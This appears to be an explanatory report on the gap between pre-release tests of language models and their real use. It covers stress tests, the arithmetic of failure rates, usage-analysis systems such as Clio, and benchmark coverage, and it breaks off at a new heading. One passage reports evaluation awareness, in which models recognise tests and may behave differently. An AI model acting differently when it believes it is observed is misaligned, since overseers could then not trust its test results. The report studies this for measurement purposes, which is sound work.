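# How well pre-release tests of language models match their real use

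## What a test result says about use after release

A language model is a program that produces text, or a series of actions on a computer, in response to what a user writes. Before releasing a new model, its developer (sometimes with outside evaluators) runs it on chosen prompts and tasks and counts how often it fails. The developer then publishes the results, usually in a document called a system card, and developers and regulators treat them as evidence of how the model will behave after release. But the public makes other requests in other circumstances, so the model may fail at a different rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

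The size of the gap depends partly on two distributions. The evaluation distribution is the mix of prompts, tasks and settings from which testers draw a test set, and the deployment distribution is the mix that occurs in use after release. The prevalence of a failure is how often it occurs in use. It is hard to interpret without its denominator, because rates per message, per conversation and per user can differ greatly.

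### Stress tests and frequency estimates

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, separates two goals that testers usually pursue together. One is to learn what a model does in situations that almost never arise, and tests for this purpose are not meant to resemble real use. The other is to learn which failures will occur after release, and how often.

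Stress tests use unusual, hard or hostile prompts to find rare failures. The prompts are unrepresentative on purpose, because a representative sample would usually miss these failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million ordinary conversations would miss it about nine times in ten, so testers who want to find it have to try to provoke it.

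The price is that the failure rate on a stress test forecasts nothing by itself. If a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 100 prompts that testers wrote in order to get harmful answers, it does not follow that 30% of users will receive one. What the testers have is proof that the model can fail in this way. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a single reproduced failure settles this question of capability, while a clean result hardly touches it. (Red-teaming is testing in which the evaluators play the attacker.)

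A stress test that finds no harmful output can still be informative, depending on how good the attackers are. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign would draw harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, that failure is nine times more likely with an acceptable model than with a dangerous one. But if the same campaign would succeed against 85% of acceptable models, failure is only one and a half times more likely with an acceptable model, and the testers learn very little. To find the 90% figure, they would have to try the campaign on a model they know to be dangerous, and according to Kaur almost no laboratory reports such a rate.

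Estimating how often a behavior will occur after release requires the opposite design, a sample as close to real use as possible. Most of what follows is about such estimates.

### Where the gap comes from

The most obvious reason test results differ from real use is that people ask for things the testers didn't include. Williams and colleagues note that test suites may be too narrow to cover the uses where a new model would fail, and that testers often select prompts because they are likely to elicit failures. Selecting difficult prompts makes the model look worse than it will be in use, while overlooking a whole kind of use can make it look better.

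A test prompt often stands alone, but in use the same prompt may come late in a long conversation, from a user who has been pushing back, or to a model with a search tool, a memory of earlier chats and a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer or business places ahead of the conversation). Any of these may change the reply. When Williams and colleagues replayed past conversations to forecast the failure rates of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, their largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the live service, and less from changes in what people asked.

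Scoring also contributes to the gap between test results and real use, and is easy to overlook. Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule and the sampling procedure as well as the model, and a stricter rule gives a higher rate for the same responses. Testers now often leave the scoring to a grader, a language model that labels whether a response shows a given behaviour, so a change of grader can look like a change in the model. The rate also depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the document that the developer Anthropic published with its model Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%), the model produced a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response is the relevant one for real use, because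 users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate it from the published figures.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to separate instances of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from a real conversation on OpenAI's service. The instances labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. They seem to have relied largely on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

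That result concerns what a model can tell when asked, and unprompted recognition was much rarer. In tests of alignment, which look for behaviour that departs from the developer's intentions, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in production. Recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour, and these rates do not measure how often it did. When it does, the resulting error is worrying because adding more prompts that are equally recognisable does not reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment since its previous edition in January 2025, and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

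### The gap as a weighted sum

Some simple arithmetic helps to keep these sources apart. Sort all requests into types. For each type, let *p* be its share of the test and *q* its share of use. Let *r* be the model's failure rate on that type in the test and *s* its failure rate on that type in use. The overall failure rate is then a weighted sum over types: Σ*pr* in the test and Σ*qs* in use. Subtract one from the other, add and subtract Σ*qr*, and the gap comes apart into two pieces:

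Σ*qs* − Σ*pr* = Σ(*q* − *p*)*r* + Σ*q*(*s* − *r*)

The part with (*q* − *p*) is the change of mix, which arises because people ask for some types of request more often, and others less often, than the testers did. The part with (*s* − *r*) is the change within types, which arises because the model fails more or less often on the same type of request than it did in the tests. Differences in setting, scoring and test recognition all affect this second part. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) use the same split in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* for algorithms that predict outcomes such as hospital readmission. Researchers in that field call the change of mix covariate shift and the change within types outcome shift.

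Here is an invented example, with numbers chosen for ease of arithmetic. A model handles three types of request.

| Request type | Share of test (*p*) | Share of use (*q*) | Failure rate in test (*r*) | Failure rate in use (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Writing | 20% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Health advice | 10% | 40% | 6% | 9% |

The test gives an overall failure rate of 1.4 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 2.2%. If health advice also fails at 6% in use, so that only the mix of tasks changes, the rate in use is 0.2 + 0.5 + 2.4 = 3.1%. Less coding lowers the rate by 1.2 points, more writing adds 0.3 and more health advice adds 1.8, for a net rise of 0.9 points. If health advice instead fails at 9% in use, perhaps because real users leave out symptoms that the test prompts spelled out, this adds another 40% of 3 points, or 1.2. The overall rate is then 4.3%, nearly double the published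 one, even though every number in the test was correct.

The split is exact but not the only one possible. If we measure the change of mix at the in-use failure rates instead of the test rates, it accounts for 1.8 of the 2.1 points, and the change within types accounts for only 0.3. The 0.9 points that move between the two parts arise because health advice became both more common and more error-prone, and arithmetic gives no reason to assign that overlap to either cause. Anyone who claims that "most of the gap" came from the mix should therefore state which failure rates they used.

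The split between changes of mix and changes within a type also depends on how narrowly the types are defined. "Health advice" covers questions about both sleep and drug doses. If users ask about doses more often than the testers did, this counts as a change within health advice in a three-type table, but as a change of mix in a finer one. Averages can also hide differences between groups. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical algorithm that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. The overall difference may not matter clinically, even though some subgroup of patients suffers a harmful drop in accuracy.

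### What reweighting can repair

If a developer learns the use shares, it can correct for the change in mix without running new tests, by weighting each test result by *q*/*p* for its type. In the example, each coding result gets a weight of one seventh, each writing result 2.5 and each health result 4, and the estimate rises from 2.2% to 3.1%.

Reweighting does not move the figure to 4.3%, because it changes how much each measured failure rate counts but not the rates themselves. The error from changes within types therefore remains. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), a paper on applying experimental results to new populations, points out that the standard assumption behind such methods accounts for the shift in the mix but rules out any other shift. The paper suggests that the observable shift in the mix can still help predict the size of the shift that can't be observed. Whether this is also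 true for language models is a separate question.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the test in the example had 1,000 prompts, 100 of them about health. After reweighting, those 100 prompts carry 40% of the weight, and the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) rises from about 0.5 to about 1.0 percentage points.

Reweighting cannot account for a type of request that the testers never tried, because the share *p* is zero, the weight *q*/*p* is undefined and *r* is unknown. If legal advice made up 5% of use and none of the test, its failures could add anything from 0 to 5 percentage points to the overall rate. That range is wider than the whole 4.3% in the example, and only new tests would narrow it.

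Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show that the remedy for a drop in accuracy depends on its cause. Their example is a model that predicts whether a person has a job. It was trained on data from West Virginia, where its accuracy is 70%, and its accuracy in Maryland is 61%. If Maryland has more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia, reweighting the West Virginia data can help. If people with the same demographics have different chances of employment in the two states, or if Maryland has groups that are rare in West Virginia, someone probably has to collect data in Maryland. Cai and colleagues add that one can compare failure rates directly only for kinds of cases that occur in both places. For a language model, some requests in use have no counterpart in the test, so their failure rates can't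 be compared this way.

### Measuring the distance between two mixes

Total variation distance measures how far apart two mixes are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each type's two shares. In the example, this is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, which means 60% of the test prompts would have to change type for the test mix to match the use mix. The distance ranges from 0, for identical mixes, to 1, for mixes with no types in common.

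The distance between the two mixes also limits how much a change of mix can affect the overall failure rate. If each response has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the failure rate within each type stays the same, the overall rate cannot change by more than the distance. Here that limit is 60 percentage points, which is too loose to be much use when the actual change is 0.9 points. Multiplying the distance by the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates gives a tighter limit of 0.6 × (6 − 1) = 3 points.

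A large distance is therefore a warning, but it doesn't measure harm. If all three request types failed at the same rate, the overall failure rate would stay the same however much the mix changed. A small distance in the mix of request types also doesn't rule out a change within each type. Ruling that out would require comparing the full distributions, including settings and outcomes, which nobody can do before the model is in use.

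### When a test finds no failures

If a test has *N* independent trials and the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *f*)^*N*. This chance is 5% when *f* is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If the failure rate were above 3/*N*, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So when a test ends with no failures, 3/*N* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

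Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for any series of more than 30 patients, to remind surgeons who reported complication rates of zero that the true rate could be higher. Kaur applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model produces no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce no harmful outputs on a test of that size 59% of the time, and about 3,000 prompts would be needed to bring that figure below 5%.

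These figures are too optimistic for most real test sets, because test writers tend to produce many variants of a few templates, and a model that handles one variant will often handle the others. Kaur works out the effect for families of 25 prompts with a modest correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same family. The prompts then carry about 29% of the information that independent ones would, so 520 of them are roughly equivalent to 150 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

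More importantly, the bound applies only to the distribution from which the testers drew their prompts. Kaur gives a simple example in which a model fails only on a kind of request that almost never occurs in the test but makes up nearly all of use. The model then passes the test and fails on nearly every request in use. Without an assumption that links the test to use, a clean result puts no upper bound on failures after release. Total variation distance can supply a loose link if we also assume that the failure rate for each type of request stays the same. With the invented mixes above, a clean run of 520 prompts would guarantee only that the failure rate in use is below about 61%.

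### External and predictive validity

Researchers who study measurement distinguish two properties of a test result. External validity is how far the result holds outside the test conditions, and predictive validity is how well it forecasts later measurements of real use. The terms vary between sources. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, follows the psychologist Samuel Messick, who used "generalizability" for whether a score carries over to other populations, settings and tasks, and "external" for whether it predicts criteria outside the test.

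A test's failure rate can help forecast failures in use even if the rate doesn't hold outside the test. If the rate in use were always three times the test rate, a developer who knew this could forecast very well by multiplying the test rate by three. Conversely, a test that copies real use faithfully may be too small to forecast a rare failure precisely.

External validity and predictive validity also require different evidence. Evaluators can argue for external validity before release by comparing the test with what they know of real use, and by stating and checking the conditions on which their conclusion depends. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls for this second step whenever someone draws a conclusion from a benchmark score. Evidence of predictive validity has to come from a track record. Someone must write down a forecast, release the model, count the failures using the test's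 scoring rule and compare the count with the forecast, preferably for several models in a row. Both kinds of evidence require knowledge of what people ask models. Developers get this mainly from aggregate usage analysis, in which software classifies large numbers of conversations and reports only group totals.

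## How developers measure what people ask

A developer has the conversations that would show its deployment distribution, but it can't simply have staff read them, because users share private and business information in them and there are far too many. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Developers therefore use a language model to read the conversations.

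The model needs categories to produce totals. Anthropic's system Clio groups similar conversations and names the groups afterwards, while OpenAI's study of ChatGPT sorts messages into categories its researchers wrote in advance. This choice affects which uses appear in the results.

### How Clio finds its categories

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system, which takes a random sample of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and records several attributes of each. Some are counts, such as the number of turns. For others, such as the language or the task, one of Anthropic's cheaper models reads the conversation and answers a question about it. The answer must be at most two sentences long and leave out names and other identifying details.

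Another program then converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the summaries into *k* clusters by putting each one in the cluster whose average is nearest. There can be many thousands of clusters.

A stronger Claude model names the clusters. For each cluster, Clio gives it 50 summaries from inside and the 50 nearest from outside, and the model writes a name and short description that distinguish the first set from the second. Thousands of clusters are too many to take in at once, so Clio also arranges them in a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best and renames each category to suit its contents. Clio repeats these steps until the top level has a manageable number of categories.

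In WildChat, a public set of chats that users agreed to share, one user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio put the request in a cluster about developing language models, then in a category about machine-learning algorithms, and finally under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". It put a philosophical question about what is epistemologically but not metaphysically real in the same top category. Neither assignment is wrong, but the top level doesn't show how much of the traffic is technical.

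Clio protects privacy at four points. The model omits private details when it summarises a conversation and again when it describes a cluster. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or separate accounts. A model then reads the cluster descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited these safeguards by having a model look for details that could identify a person or a small group. It found them in about 10% of raw conversations, about 1.5% of summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The paper gives the size of the audit sample as 5,000 conversations in one place and 25,000 in another. The auditing model was 98% accurate on a separate set of 1,237 examples.

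### Testing Clio on known topics

Nobody knows the true mix of topics on Claude.ai, so Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Claude wrote 19,476 conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. On a second set about 18 concerning subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness on such subjects, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

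The 94% measures how well Clio summarises and groups conversations when the researchers give it the 20 correct topics and have it assign its small clusters to them. It does not show whether Clio could have found sensible broad categories unaided. When Clio did have to find its own, the researchers judged the results by inspection. Most categories made sense, but many questions about geopolitics were put in one that combined explaining complex topics with troubleshooting technology.

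Real conversations are also messier than artificial ones. In a manual check of 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, 96% of the summaries were accurate. The errors came mainly from long conversations on several topics, where the summaries tended to leave out some requests and keep the more harmful ones. This helps a team looking for abuse, but it biases estimates of how often people make each kind of request.

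### What Clio found on Claude

The main results come from one million conversations on the Free and Pro plans between October 17 and 24, 2024. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, with over 10% of conversations. Writing, research and education each accounted for 6% to 10%. Narrower categories included uses that few test writers would have thought of, such as interpreting dreams, running tabletop role-playing games and modelling traffic flow. The mix also varied by language. Elder care, for instance, came up more often in Japanese and Chinese conversations.

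Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. Claude gave each of 500,000 conversations a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), so the clusters where they disagreed were worth inspecting for classifier mistakes.

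Some clusters had many flags but low concern scores. The classifiers flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information. They also flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures and programming questions about security. In other clusters they missed a great deal, and often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

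A classifier could score perfectly on a test set of threats and polite questions and still misjudge conversations about Dungeons & Dragons if nobody had included the game in the set. But the concern score is itself a model's judgement. It matched human ratings fairly well on the same 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84), and Tamkin and colleagues treated it as correct when they compared it with the classifiers. That comparison would not reveal any kind of harm that both the scoring model and the classifiers miss.

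### Fixed categories for ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. Software removed identifying details, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the messages. The model's input also included up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear without context. Since each conversation contributes one message regardless of length, the resulting shares are probably closer to shares of conversations than of messages, although the paper describes them as shares of messages.

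The researchers used five classifiers:

- whether a message probably relates to paid work;
- which of 24 topics it belongs to, which they then merged into seven broader ones;
- whether the user is asking for information or advice, wants ChatGPT to do a task, or is merely expressing something;
- which of 332 work activities it matches in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks and activities they involve;
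- whether the user's next message suggests satisfaction with the reply (for this they used the larger GPT-5).

It is easier to compare months using a fixed list of categories than using clusters that a model creates anew for each sample. But if people start using ChatGPT for something that isn't on the list, the new use goes into "other" or the closest category.

Practical guidance (which includes tutoring and how-to advice), writing and seeking information made up about 77% of use. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, while practical guidance stayed near 29%. Technical help, which covers programming, calculation and data analysis, fell from 12% to about 5%. Multimedia rose from 2% to just over 7%. If we treat the remaining small topics as one, the total variation distance between the two months is about 0.19, so roughly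 a fifth of use changed topic.

Over the whole period, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. (The paper's conclusion gives 1% for expressing, evidently an error.) Asking and expressing grew faster than doing, and by late June 2025 the split was about 52% asking, 35% doing and 14% expressing.

The largest change was in the share of messages unrelated to work, which rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work use more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million messages a day, but other use grew eightfold. Chatterji and colleagues found that most of the shift came from existing users changing their habits, and less from new users who wanted different things. A developer therefore can't assume that its mix of uses will stay the same once its user base stabilizes.

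### How far to trust the labels

The researchers could not read ChatGPT messages, so they checked the classifiers on WildChat. Up to three people and the model labelled the same messages, 149 for most classifiers and 100 for the O*NET activities. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of labels always match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance.

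| Classifier | Model and human majority | One human and another |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Broad topic | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| User satisfaction | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The work labels seem reliable, which supports the finding that non-work use has grown. The topic labels are less reliable, partly because "seeking information" and "practical guidance" overlap, though people also disagree with each other about topics. The satisfaction labels are nearly useless for a single message but somewhat informative across many. When users had clicked thumbs-up, the classifier was 9.5 times as likely to label the next message good as bad.

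All these figures measure performance on WildChat. The classifiers' error rates may be different on ChatGPT if its users write differently or about different things.

### There is no single deployment distribution

Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. Chatterji and colleagues give a figure of 33% for Claude, which they took from the first paper in Anthropic's series of usage reports, the Anthropic Economic Index. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Claude figure is a share of conversations that might involve an occupational task, while the ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages.

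Counting only ChatGPT messages about work makes the comparison fairer. Technical help made up 18% of these in July 2024 and just over 10% a year later, and programming is only part of technical help. Coding's share of work use was therefore at least two to three times as high on Claude as on ChatGPT. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from who uses each product. Among ChatGPT users in computer-related occupations, technical help made up 37% of work messages, roughly in line with the Claude figure.

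Coding's share also depends on which of a developer's products are counted. In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced, in ordinary chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%, while code and other technical work came to about a sixth. That figure leaves out Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Similarly, Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help on ChatGPT may have declined because programmers have moved to coding agents and to the API, the interface through which other software calls a model. OpenAI's models may therefore be writing as much code as before, with more of it outside ChatGPT.

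*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the group. It analysed 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, drawn from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search and unpaid use of the Gemini API. Its method combines the two designs. Software clusters the conversations, much as Clio does, and then maps the clusters to official lists of occupations, work tasks and household activities.

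Researchers outside the AI companies have tried the same thing with public data. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) matched the English chats in WildChat to O*NET tasks.

The products differ widely in how much of their use falls outside work:

| Product | Period | Use outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app and AI Mode | April 2026 | 86% |
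| ChatGPT consumer plans | June 2025 | 73% |
| WildChat, English chats | From 2023 | 53% |
| Claude chat and Cowork | Spring 2026 | About 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends |

The Claude row is a little low because Anthropic counts coursework separately from personal use. Even so, a test set that matched Claude's traffic would be a poor match for Gemini's. WildChat's 53% is the same as ChatGPT's figure for June 2024, as Somerstep and colleagues note. They also write that the share of work use on ChatGPT had risen by 2025, but it had fallen to 27%.

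The studies also differ on which jobs use AI most and how deeply they use it. Computing ranks first in Anthropic's first index, while the arts rank first in WildChat. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and found many requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, which is one likely reason for the difference.

Depth here means the share of an occupation's tasks for which people use AI. Anthropic's first index estimated that 4% of occupations used it for at least 75% of their tasks. Google's figure is 3% and WildChat's is 0.4%. These figures depend partly on how much data each estimate used, because a rare task is more likely to appear in a larger sample. Somerstep and colleagues adjusted their threshold for this, but any such adjustment is rough.

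Iscenko and colleagues found that users tried to hand over a whole task in less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work. Axios' *Google* (2026), a news report on the study, notes that Anthropic reported more automation. The difference may come from the users or the definitions, and Google's researchers say their classifier for users' intentions still needs refinement.

Microsoft's studies of its Copilot chatbot are harder to compare with the others. Tamkin and colleagues cite an analysis of 80,000 Bing Copilot conversations that yielded 25 broad categories. A later Microsoft study, by Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), matched conversations to O*NET's 332 intermediate activities, as OpenAI's study did, but not to individual tasks. Its results therefore don't show what share of an occupation's tasks people bring to Copilot.

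### Who and what the samples leave out

Chatterji and colleagues excluded business, enterprise and education plans. They also excluded consumer users who used ChatGPT without logging in, gave their age as under 18 or had opted out of sharing their messages for training. They left out deleted conversations and those from deactivated or banned accounts.

Each exclusion has a good reason, and most probably matter little for estimating how many people write emails with ChatGPT, but they matter more for forecasting failures. OpenAI bans accounts for misuse, so the sample underrepresents it. Teenagers may need different protections than adults do, and people may be especially likely to delete conversations they found embarrassing or distressing. Public data has a similar gap, because the version of WildChat that Somerstep and colleagues used contains only non-toxic exchanges.

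The published Claude results in *Clio* exclude business customers and the API. Google's study leaves out paid API use and the AI features in products such as Google Workspace, so Iscenko and colleagues warn that it may underrepresent professional use. Developers usually release a model into several of these products at once, so a failure rate estimated from one product is weak evidence of the rate across all of them.

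The results also depend on when developers sample conversations. Until June 2026, the Economic Index used samples of about a week. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from February 5 to 12. In the newer continuous sampling, conversations about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An estimate of April failures based on a February sample would therefore have given tax advice too little weight.

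What people ask also differs from what they do for a living. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for other things. A study's claim that an occupation "uses AI" usually means that someone asked for help with a task that belongs to that occupation.

### Why small categories are the least reliable

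Suppose a grader correctly labels 90% of the messages that belong to a category and wrongly includes 1% of those that don't. If the category's true share is 40%, the measured share will be 36% + 0.6% = 36.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true share is 1%, the measured share will be 0.9% + 0.99%, or about 1.9%. That is nearly double the true share, and more than half of the messages the grader put in the category don't belong there.

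We can correct for this if we know both error rates. Let *a* be the share of true members that the grader labels correctly and *b* the share of other messages that it wrongly adds. If the reported share is *o*, the true share is (*o* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). In the example, this gives (1.89 − 1)/(90 − 1) = 1%, the true share. But for a rare category the result depends almost entirely on *b*, and we can't estimate *b* accurately enough from a small validation set.

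Chatterji and colleagues report that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection. A validation set of 149 messages with the same mix as ChatGPT would contain about three of these. Even if the grader wrongly put none of the other 146 messages in this category, the rule of three implies that its rate of false additions could still be as high as 2%, which is as large as the whole category. Chatterji and colleagues report agreement figures only for the seven broad topics, not for the 24 finer ones that include relationships and programming.

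The classifier could also be undercounting messages about relationships. On WildChat, it assigned fewer messages than people did to self-expression, the broad topic that includes relationships. The true share may well be higher than 1.9%, and the estimate isn't precise to a tenth of a percentage point. Rarer subjects, such as mental-health crises, are even harder to count this way.

Mapping requests to occupations can also greatly overstate how much an occupational group uses AI. Somerstep and colleagues found surprisingly heavy use in "protective service" occupations, which include police and firefighters, because their software had matched translation requests to a task in that group.

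### What privacy thresholds hide

Iscenko and colleagues discarded every cluster with fewer than 10 users. A kind of request that occurs once in 10 million interactions would appear only once or twice in their sample, so their results would not include it.

OpenAI's threshold is higher. Chatterji and colleagues gave no separate figure for any work activity with fewer than 100 users in the sample. With about 1.1 million sampled messages, this leaves activities rarer than roughly 1 in 11,000 without a figure of their own. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, an activity just below that frequency would account for almost 240,000 messages a day. When the researchers broke work activities down by the user's occupation, they could report only one activity for legal occupations and none for seven other groups.

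Anthropic drops its thresholds when it uses Clio to look for abuse, and a small number of staff can trace the results back to accounts. It found a network of accounts this way that were producing text to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, and the scheme was visible only from the similarity between conversations. Even without thresholds, Clio needs a pattern across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

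Usage analysis can provide the shares of common requests, the *q* in the weighted sum, but it provides very little information about rare requests. It also doesn't provide the failure rates. For example, a study can show that 10% of ChatGPT messages are requests for tutoring without showing how often the tutoring was wrong.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI and Anthropic have published most of their prompts, and OpenAI has released labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages. Outsiders can therefore test the classifiers on public chats, but they can't rerun the studies on the original conversations. Anthropic also withholds the number of clusters, because an abuser could use it to work out how much activity would escape notice. OpenAI doesn't disclose the prompt for its satisfaction classifier, the least reliable of the five. The outside company that supplied the occupational data for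 the ChatGPT study deleted the data when the work was done.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives companies a reason to keep usage data private, because these data reveal who their customers are. Outsiders who want to check the published figures have to repeat the method on conversations from a different set of users, as Somerstep and colleagues did. When their results differ from Anthropic's, as they did on the arts and computing, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the users and how much from the software that sorted the conversations.

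## Benchmark tasks compared with the tasks people bring

Most pre-release tests of what a model can do are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers noticed early that these tasks differ from what people ask for. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues compared 94,145 samples of conversations with GPT models against 2,911 research datasets in *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023). Over two thirds of the datasets tested question answering or text classification, while users almost always wanted free-form text. The coding benchmarks, however, resembled users' coding requests fairly well.

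Later studies sort benchmark tasks and real activities into the same categories, usually those of O*NET, to compare the share of tasks and the share of activities in each category. The results depend heavily on which real activities the studies include.

### Agent benchmarks and the job market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared agent benchmarks with US employment. These benchmarks test whether a model can finish a job of several steps on a computer, such as booking a trip on a website or repairing a program. The study found 43 of them, with 72,342 tasks in all. Many tasks within a benchmark were near-duplicates, so the researchers sampled the larger benchmarks five tasks at a time and stopped when new tasks added few new categories, which left 10,288 tasks.

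GPT-5 then labeled each task description with every category that applied from two O*NET lists, one of domains and one of skills. The domain list has 23 job families, such as management or legal work, which branch into occupations and their tasks. The skill list has 41 general work activities, such as getting information or working with computers.

The paper gives two accounts of how people checked these labels. In the main text, two annotators and the model agreed on about 91% of domain labels and 89% of skill labels in a sample of 90 tasks. In the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. Many disagreements came from vague tasks such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing.

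Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of categories that at least one benchmark task touches:

coverage = (distinct categories with at least one task) / (all categories in the list)

Together the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families in the domain list (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities in the skill list (85.4%). No single benchmark covers more than GDPval, an OpenAI set of tasks from working professionals, which covers 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of skills. SWE-bench, a widely used test of repairing real software, covers 13.0% of domains and 17.1% of skills.

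Coverage is a weak measure, because one legal task counts as much as ten thousand programming tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore also counted how many examples fall in each domain. Computer and mathematical work dominates, though it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Other kinds of work that people do mostly on computers get very little:

| Job family | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
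|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

With labels wrong about one time in ten, the large share for computing is secure, but the true share for legal work could easily be several times higher or lower than 0.3%. (The digital shares are also a language model's judgement.)

Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. Their examples cluster in getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each occupation by the activity's importance to it. Few examples involve dealing with other people, which most jobs require. Wang and colleagues think benchmark writers choose tasks for convenience, preferring ones they can state in a few lines and check automatically.

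The shares also depend on the sampling rule. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) contain 68% of the original 72,342 tasks but only 14% of the sampled ones. Having more tasks also does not lead developers to give a benchmark more attention.

Wang and colleagues also left out single-step tests such as exam questions, which they say already cover simple subtasks in many of the neglected domains. But adding other kinds of tests doesn't seem to close the gap in management. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, assigned 452 public benchmarks of all kinds to the same 41 work activities and found none for physical or managerial activities. His count is stricter because he labelled each benchmark by what it mainly measures, whereas Wang and colleagues labelled each task with everything it involves.

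### Benchmarks built from conversations

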